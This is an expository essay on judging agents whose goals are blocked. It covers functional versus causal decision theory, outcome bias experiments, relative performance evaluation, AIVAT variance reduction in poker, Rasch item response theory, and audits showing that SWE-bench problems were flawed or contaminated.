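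Chloe would also hold fixed how often the money is there. She asks how a two-boxer would have done in the long run that Erica faces, and the two-boxer always comes out ahead. But this method fails in another game, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to open. A player who always opens the black door averages $20. In that player's long run, the money is usually behind the white door, so someone who always opened the white door would average $80. Chloe's method therefore makes it irrational to always open the black door, and the same calculation makes it irrational to always open the white one.

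The method goes wrong because it compares a predictable player with an imaginary rival whom the predictor can't predict. After several more attempts, Chloe stops looking for a long run that is fair to both players. She concludes that people show their rationality in the wealth they *create* over the long run, not in the wealth they end up with. Taking the transparent box always adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left. Her conclusion seems to state the causal view better than a comparison of bank balances does, but it doesn't help at a jammed safe, where neither A nor B can create any wealth.

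### Problems that are fair to every agent

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject both of the usual theories. They think an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent reaches the same decision as the agent. A functional decision theorist therefore expects the box to be full if she takes only that one and empty if she takes both, so she takes only one.

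She doesn't treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, evidential decision theory advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory permits it, because a lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's decision.

Someone can make any decision theory look good by rewarding the agents that follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. It usually does badly, but it does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that use this rule. Causal theorists can say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers", regardless of how they reach their decisions.

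Yudkowsky and Soares propose comparing decision theories only on fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. A problem would be unfair if a predictor scanned the agent's brain and punished it for using causal decision theory, or rewarded it now for what it would do in some other problem. They say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory.

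Even a fair problem can leave an agent no way to succeed. In one version of the old tale about an appointment with Death, Death perfectly predicts where a man in Damascus will be tomorrow and goes there. Fleeing to Aleppo costs the equivalent of $1,000 and can't save him. A functional decision theorist stays and keeps the $1,000. A causal decision theorist who expects to stay thinks he would be safer in Aleppo, but once he expects to go, he thinks he would be safer in Damascus. Under one version of causal decision theory, he flees 49.95% of the time.

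Suppose somebody offers the man, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide where he goes, he has a 50% chance of living. The causal theorist declines because, by his calculation, he already has about that chance without the coin. The functional theorist buys it. An agent whose goal is blocked can show intelligence by saving its effort and by spotting the one thing that could still help.

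### Whether anyone can draw the line

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that doing best on fair problems is a weak recommendation when nobody can define the fair problems or say why they matter. He adds that the claim to do best begs the question, because causal theorists hold the boxes' contents fixed when calculating expected payoffs and therefore think that taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff.

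MacAskill's most useful example is a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He can do better than chance without modeling anyone's reasoning. An Englishwoman who takes one box will probably find it empty, so the outcome doesn't depend only on what she does. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are closer to this than to simulating them. If he is right, few realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are fair, and functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes in most of them.

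MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates a predictor from a mere cause. Suppose some physical condition makes people take one box and also, by a separate route, causes money to appear in it. Functional decision theory treats this as a coincidence and recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that a clerk checks for the condition and puts the money in by hand. The clerk is making a prediction, so the theory presumably recommends taking only one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that the clerk should matter, especially since we can imagine clerks who understand less and less of what they are doing.

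He also doesn't think there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours doesn't, it may be calculating something different or just writing numbers differently. This is a problem for any definition of fairness that forbids rewarding agents for their algorithm, because people would first have to agree on what the algorithm is.

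Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, questions what it means for one kind of agent to do better than another. When both boxes are transparent, an agent leaves with $1,000 more if it takes both, whatever it sees in them. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the million there. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but the engineer would then also have to consider whether anyone is waiting to punish agents that use functional decision theory.

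The 2026 forum exchange *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* repeats this objection, using the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. The reply is that a government could pass such a law against any theory, which is part of why people call these problems unfair. This is correct, since such a law can't help to rank theories. But the reply works only because the law is so clearly unfair.

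Yudkowsky and Soares found a harder case themselves. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist called Fiona and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. Fiona always does what her copy does, so she is always punished, while other agents may escape. Yet the problem seems fair by the informal definition, because the punishment depends only on what people do. Leike and Hutter's environment that punishes AIXI's first action singles out an agent in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare Fiona's result with that of a rival who must act differently from a copy of *himself*, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

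An experiment can separate many of the other cases. The experimenter offers each person a $2,000 bonus for taking only one box and tells the predictor about it. The Englishwoman now takes one box, but a predictor who looks only at nationality still leaves it empty, and the one who looks at eye colour doesn't change his behaviour either. A predictor who models her reasoning fills the box. If giving an agent a reason to choose differently changes both the choice and the reward, the predictor is responding to the choice. The experiment doesn't settle Fiona's case, because her copy would respond to the bonus too.

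### The guard with a rule and the guard with a grudge

Suppose two guards look after safes like the one in the example. One follows a rule and jams the bolt for anyone he expects to use the clue. The other has a grudge against A and jams the bolt for A, whatever A is going to do. Both act before the agents arrive. If neither guard makes mistakes, A opens 0% of the safes and B opens 0.1%, so a strict outcome-based definition ranks B above A whichever guard is on duty.

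If A doesn't know about the guards, we should judge it the same way in both cases. It chose the best policy given what it knew, because the clue was good evidence about the code and nothing suggested that using it would jam the bolt. B scored higher only because it ignored the clue in a building where somebody punishes agents for using it, or where somebody dislikes A.

The cases differ in whether A can improve its score. If A starts entering random codes, the guard with a rule leaves the bolt alone, and A opens one safe in a thousand. The guard with a grudge jams the bolt whatever A does, which is clearly unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

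Whether the rule is fair depends on how the guard words it. He might jam the bolt for anyone he expects to enter all ten codes that fit the clue. This rule concerns only what agents do, so it is fair. An agent that knows the rule can enter nine of those codes and one other, and open the safe 90% of the time. A's failure would count against it if it knew the rule and still entered all ten.

If the guard instead objects to *any* use of the clue in choosing codes, he is punishing a way of deciding, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unfair. An informed agent can then do no better than copy B and choose at random. People could dispute this classification too, because reading a clue is also something an agent does.

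The right response to the stricter rule depends on when A learns of it. If A learns the rule before the guard makes his prediction, it should commit to ignoring the clue, perhaps by asking a friend to burn it. Even causal theorists agree, since the commitment would cause the guard to leave the bolt alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist would gladly commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction.

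If A learns the rule only after the guard has left, it faces a version of Newcomb's problem. The bolt is already either sound or jammed. If it is sound, using the clue opens the safe for certain, and if it is jammed, nothing will. Causal decision theory therefore says to use the clue. The other two theories say to ignore it if the guard is never wrong. But his accuracy matters a great deal:

| Guard | A's chance if it uses the clue | A's chance if it enters random codes |
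|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, never wrong | 0% | 0.1% |
| Strict rule, right 99% of the time | 1% | 0.099% |
| Grudge against A | 0% | 0% |

With a guard who is right 99% of the time, A finds a sound bolt in only 1% of cases but always opens those safes. If it ignored the clue, it would find a sound bolt 99% of the time but have only a 0.1% chance of guessing the code. Using the clue is about ten times better, so all three theories recommend it, and A would outscore B by about ten to one. The guard has to be right more than 99.9% of the time for ignoring the clue to be the better choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to be right just over 50.05% of the time for one-boxers to come out ahead. The threshold is lower there because one-boxers give up just $1,000 for a chance at a million, while an agent that ignores the clue gives up nearly all its chance of opening a sound safe.

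The theories still disagree about a guard who is never or almost never wrong. MacAskill suggests judging actions and dispositions separately, so a person with the best disposition can sometimes act wrongly because of it. On this approach, it is better to be an agent that ignores the clue, because the guard leaves such agents alone, but once the guard has gone, using the clue is the better act.

A critic may find this too convenient, since an agent can't be the sort that ignores clues and also use this one. MacAskill's bomb example makes the choice harder. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the agent to choose the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so.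 According to MacAskill, functional decision theory says to take the left-hand box, because agents that do so almost never find a bomb in it.

Abram Demski defends this advice in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He says we should evaluate a policy over all the ways an agent could have ended up in the situation, and that an agent that always takes the left-hand box nearly always saves $100 and survives. He is right about the policy, but the agent in the example can already see the bomb. Agent A would be in a similar position if it learned the rule after the guard had gone, and then saw for itself that the bolt was sound. If it then chose codes at random, it would give up a certain success to remain the kind of agent that the guard leaves alone. If A will never meet another such guard, it should use the clue.

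## What a failure reveals about the agent

A guard who can predict what agent A will do must already know a lot about how it chooses, but most observers know far less. They see an agent enter the room, hear later whether the safe opened, and must infer from this whether the agent was the kind that uses clues. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much they can learn.

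### One failure and one success

Suppose an observer thinks that A and B are equally likely to be in the room, and knows that the guard has jammed half of the safes at random. If A and B make 2,000 visits each, both find 1,000 sound safes. A opens all of them and B opens one. A therefore accounts for 1,000 of the 2,999 failures, or 33%, and 1,000 of the 1,001 successes.

If the guard jams a share q of the safes, the same reasoning gives:

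probability of A after a failure = q / (q + 1 − 0.001 × (1 − q))

The top line is A's chance of failing, since A fails only when the bolt is jammed. The bottom line adds B's chance of failing.

| Share of safes jammed | Probability of A after one failure | Probability of A after one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% |
| Half | 33.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 in 10 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| 99 in 100 | 49.7% | 99.9% |
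| All | 50% | No agent succeeds |

When every bolt works, a single failure rules out A. The more bolts the guard jams, the less the observer learns from a failure, until a failure hardly changes the odds. A success remains just as strong as evidence, because random jamming reduces both agents' chances of success in the same proportion.

A success is strong evidence for A here only because B hardly ever guesses the code. If the lock allowed 5,000 tries and B never repeated a code, B would open half of the sound safes, and a success would raise the probability of A only to 67%. On easy tasks, a failure at a sound safe is better evidence than a success.

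Repeated failures can provide much more evidence than a single failure, but only if they happen at different safes. Ten failures at ten safes bring the probability of A below 0.1% when half the safes are jammed, but only to 47.5% when 99% are jammed. The observer learns hardly more from ten visits to the same safe than from one, since one bent bolt would explain all ten failures.

When an agent fails to open the safe, an observer who sees that the bolt works can rule out A, but one who sees that it is jammed learns nothing about the agent. The guard's motives also matter, because if he has a grudge against A and jams the bolt only for A, anyone who opens the safe must be B.

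A record of the codes would be even better. A's first code always fits the clue, while B's fits one time in a thousand, so a first code that fits makes it 99.9% likely that the agent is A, even if the safe is jammed. Once the observer has seen all ten codes, whether the door opened gives no further evidence about the agent, because the only other thing that affects it is the bolt.

### How people judge decisions that turn out badly

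People often let the result affect how they judge a decision, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In 1662 the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld complained that people blame a wise agent for bad effects that happen "through chance or through malicious opposition". *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes his complaint and reports five experiments that tested whether people do this.

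In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, success raised the rating by 0.70.

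Each student saw both versions of a case, well separated in the list, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. This probably made the effect of outcomes on ratings look smaller than it was. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no but still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight said, wrongly, that outcomes hadn't affected their ratings.

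The students might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Even when he took the $200, then, the ratings depended partly on the result of a gamble he hadn't taken.

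In the fifth experiment, students' willingness to let a partner choose for them depended more on his results than on his reasoning. They imagined a partner who twice chose between two decks of cards and drew a card, with each red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was half red and the other was a mystery. If the partner drew a black card from the mystery deck and put it back, switching to the half-red deck was sensible, because the black card suggested that the mystery deck had few red ones. A red card suggested the opposite, so switching after one was less sensible. But when the partner switched from the mystery deck and won both times, 13 students became more willing to let him choose for them and one became less willing. When he switched and lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

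These were small samples of students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version. They published their plan in advance. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, and the same decision by the patient 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which are large effects. The original figures for this case were 0.53 and 0.21, but those participants saw both versions and could try to be consistent, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

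The replication leaves some doubt, however, about whether the effect is a bias. Only 44 participants said that outcomes definitely or probably shouldn't count, and the average answer was well towards the "should count" end of the scale. Those 44 showed the effect (d = 0.64), but most of the others were judging as they thought they should, and some may have understood a "correct" decision to mean one that worked. Baron and Hershey had considered this possibility, and their fourth experiment used only ratings from people who accepted that outcomes were irrelevant to the ratings. The effect was smaller but still present.

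### When outcomes are fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can help people judge a decision. They distinguish what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. The outcome is irrelevant if the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, but if the decision-maker had private information, the outcome is a clue to it. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, and governments set up inquiries into disasters for this reason. Outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to lie about what they knew.

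Bayes' rule supports this argument. Suppose that half of a hospital's surgeons are careful and lose 8% of their patients, and the other half are careless and lose 16%. If a patient dies and nobody knows which kind of surgeon operated, the probability that the surgeon was careless rises from 50% to 67%. If the patient lives, it falls only to 48%. A death is fair evidence of carelessness, though far from proof. But if a colleague watched the whole operation and saw that the surgeon took every precaution, the death shouldn't change her opinion of the surgeon.

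According to Lipshitz's *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), Hershey and Baron's *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) criticised research that had failed to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because rain wets the grass and the grass is wet, it must have rained. He added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias.

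His second point is reasonable. The first doesn't count against the hospital example, because wet grass does make it more likely that it rained, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. The inference becomes a fallacy when the judge treats it as certain or forgets that a garden sprinkler could also have wet the grass. In the safe example, a jammed bolt is the other possible explanation, and an observer who doesn't know how often guards jam bolts can't tell how much a failure reveals about the agent.

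### Judging people by their rivals' results

Employers have a similar difficulty when they can't see how hard a manager works, which the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). In his model, an owner sees only results, which depend on both effort and chance, and decides how to tie the manager's pay to those results. Paying for results encourages effort, but it also exposes a cautious manager to risk, and she will want compensation for that.

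Holmström showed that the owner gains by tying the manager's pay to a further measure whenever it carries information about her effort that the results don't already contain. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The owner in the model can work out how hard the manager will choose to work under any given contract, so he isn't trying to discover what kind of person she is. But a measure is useful to him for the same reason that evidence is useful in Bayes' rule, which is that its probability depends on what the manager did.

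Other people's results can help separate an agent's performance from its circumstances. Suppose Nina sells 60 ice creams on a wet day and 110 on a hot one, while the other sellers on her beach average 40 and 130. She sold more on the hot day, but she did better than her rivals only on the wet one. Comparing her with sellers who had the same weather removes most of its effect. This is called relative performance evaluation, and it works as long as the rivals face the same conditions.

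What an agent's failure reveals about it can depend on events it had no influence over. Suppose that on any given day the guard jams either every safe in the building or none, with equal probability. An agent's failure on Tuesday lowers the probability that it is A from 50% to 33%. The observer then learns whether another agent, who always uses clues correctly, also failed that day. If it did, all the safes must have been jammed, and the probability returns to 50%. If it succeeded, no safe was jammed, and the probability falls to 0%.

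Many accountants follow a different rule, the controllability principle, under which managers should answer only for what they control. Taken literally, this rule forbids comparing Nina with other sellers, because she doesn't control what they sell. Her employer would then have to judge her by her own sales alone, which depend heavily on weather she doesn't control either. The informativeness principle protects her better, although the controllability principle sounds like the obvious way to be fair to somebody who is blocked. The accountants' rule does have practical advantages. It is easy to understand, and it avoids tying a manager's pay to beating her rivals, since she may find it easier to harm them than to improve.

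In practice, companies often do neither. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan estimated how much of American companies' performance came from events outside the chief executive's control, such as changes in the price of oil, and measured how the executive's pay responded to that part alone. Pay rose about as much for a dollar of luck as for a dollar of performance in general. Better-governed companies, such as those with a large shareholder on the board, paid less for luck.

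Bertrand and Mullainathan took this as evidence that many chief executives have too much influence over their own pay. The difference between well-governed and badly governed companies supports their interpretation, but there are other explanations. When oil is expensive, a rival oil company might offer an executive more, so her own company has to raise her pay to keep her. Or directors may judge her decisions more favorably when profits are high, as Baron and Hershey's students judged the physician's decision more favorably when the outcome was good.

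### Taking the luck out of poker

Researchers can remove much of the luck from poker results because they know the odds of drawing each card. This correction is badly needed, since luck can hide even large differences in skill. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

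*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that needs far fewer poker hands. It starts with a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth to the player. After each chance event, the method takes the average estimate over all the possible outcomes, subtracts the estimate for the actual outcome, and adds the difference to the player's result.

Suppose the next card is good with probability 1/4, and the player will win an estimated 30 chips after a good card and lose an estimated 2 after any other. The average estimate is 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 2 = 6. If a good card comes, the correction is 6 − 30 = −24, so a player who wins 40 chips gets credit for 16. If another card comes, the correction is 6 + 2 = 8, so a player who loses 5 chips gets credit for 3.

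Over many deals, the corrections average 0.25 × (−24) + 0.75 × 8 = 0, so they can't make a player look better or worse in the long run. This holds even if the estimates are bad. Suppose somebody thinks that the good card costs the player 10 chips and that each of the others wins her 10. The average is then 5, so the corrections are 15 and −5, which still average 0. Bad estimates can, however, fail to remove the luck, or even add to it.

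AIVAT applies the same correction to a player's own random choices if the judge knows how the player makes them. A program that bluffs 30% of the time will sometimes bluff at the right moment by luck, and the judge can subtract that luck too. AIVAT also uses the other private cards the player could have held. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way, so the judge can work out the result for each possible hand and take a weighted average.

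Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game Claudico played. It reduced the standard deviation of the results, a measure of their spread, from 26.0 chips a hand to 8.1. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a judge using AIVAT needs about a tenth as many. In a much smaller game, with nearly perfect estimates, the reduction was 99.8%. The reduction fell to between 48% and 75% when one player called or raised at random, because the estimates were based on sensible play.

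The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker at tables with five professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, say that Pluribus finished the experiment with a loss, but that AIVAT still showed it to be superhuman. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reported that Pluribus won at a rate of 48 thousandths of a big blind, which is presumably the rate after AIVAT's correction.

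A program that lost and then won after a correction may arouse suspicion, and Kim and Sandholm show how a dishonest judge could exploit the method. They chose the estimates for the Pluribus hands after looking at the cards, to make the corrected results as steady as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds a hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, they could make Pluribus look like a certain winner or a certain loser. The corrections average zero only if the estimates don't depend on which cards came up, so the judge must choose them before seeing the cards. Kim and Sandholm stress that they consider the original result correct.

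At the safe, this kind of correction reduces noise but doesn't solve the problem of a single jammed bolt. Suppose the guard jams half the safes, and the judge values a sound safe at 1 and a jammed one at 0, for an average of 0.5. The judge then adds 0.5 to an agent's score at a jammed safe and subtracts 0.5 at a sound one. A scores 0.5 whether its safe is jammed or not. B also scores 0.5 at a jammed safe, but nearly always −0.5 at a sound one. The judge can therefore tell A from B after one visit to a sound safe, but not after a visit to a jammed one.

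AIVAT also requires known probabilities, so it can't correct for an opponent whose strategy is secret or a guard whose habits nobody has recorded.

### Separating ability from difficulty

When nobody knows how hard a task is, a judge can estimate its difficulty from how other people did. Witmer did this with pass rates on his formboard, but a pass rate also depends on who took the test. Item response theory, which many testing organisations use, estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together.

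The simplest version comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This has the same form as the chess rating formula, with a question in place of the opponent. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 12% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of 3.

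Ability and difficulty both affect every answer, but a judge can use the formula to separate them. Suppose that, of the people who got exactly one of two questions right, 88 got the first and 12 got the second. Greater ability raises the odds of answering either question correctly by the same factor, so it cancels out, and the ratio of 88 to 12 depends only on the questions. The second question is harder by the natural logarithm of 88/12, or about 2 units. A judge can repeat this with other pairs until all the questions are on one scale.

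The next step is to find the ability that best fits each person's answers. Suppose Omar gets 7 out of 10 on questions with a difficulty of 0, and Lena gets 4 out of 10 on questions with a difficulty of 2. Omar's ability is ln(7/3), or about 0.8. Lena's is 2 + ln(4/6), or about 1.6. Lena is probably more able even though she answered fewer questions correctly, but ten questions each is weak evidence.

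A question that nobody can answer has no effect on anyone's estimated ability here, because its estimated difficulty is infinite and everyone's chance of success is 0. The same would be true of a safe that the guard had jammed for everyone, so a judge wouldn't have to exclude it beforehand the way Hernández-Orallo and Dowe excluded hopeless environments.

The model fails if the guard jams safes only for A, because the model assumes that a question is equally hard for any two people of equal ability. Testing organisations check this assumption by comparing groups. If boys and girls with the same overall score do very differently on one question, something other than the intended ability may be affecting the answers. This check can find a few unfair questions among many fair ones. But if the guard jams every safe A tries, A has no fair results to compare with the unfair ones, and the model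 will estimate A's ability as very low.

More complex versions of the theory also estimate how strongly success on each question depends on ability. Sometimes strong candidates fail a question more often than weak ones. A likely reason is that the answer key is wrong.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of AI systems, consists of 500 programming problems taken from faults that people had reported and repaired in publicly available software. An AI model receives the report and the faulty code and has to write a repair. It passes if the repair satisfies automatic tests that the model can't see. Before OpenAI published the set in 2024, three engineers reviewed every problem to weed out unfair ones.

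The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these problems.

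In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the report didn't mention. One set of tests, for instance, called a function named `get_annotation`, so a working repair failed if its author had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Models often fixed the reported fault and failed because of the other two. Another 5.1% had assorted flaws.

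The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had selected problems that o3 tended to fail, which were the most likely to be flawed. It found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If all of those were impossible to solve and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model scored only 3 points below that, so most of its remaining failures could have been on impossible problems.

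But models were also passing problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a setting with that name. The published software, or notes about it, had evidently been in its training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems.

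A success remains good evidence when many tasks are blocked, but it is weaker evidence if the agent may have already had the answer. Suppose half of the agents that ignore the clue have seen the safe's code written down. An agent that opens a sound safe is then only 67% likely to be A, instead of 99.9%. If an agent gets the right result on a task that nobody could do from the instructions alone, the success mainly shows that it had other information.

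OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Experienced engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

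OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, since its own models compete on them, but it also reported flaws that inflate models' scores. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the problems was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The best model's score is further evidence of inflation. If 27.4% of the problems are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken problems amounting to at least 7.7% of the set, or at least 14.4% by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may reflect good guesses about what the tests required, but a judge would have to review passes as well as failures to find out.
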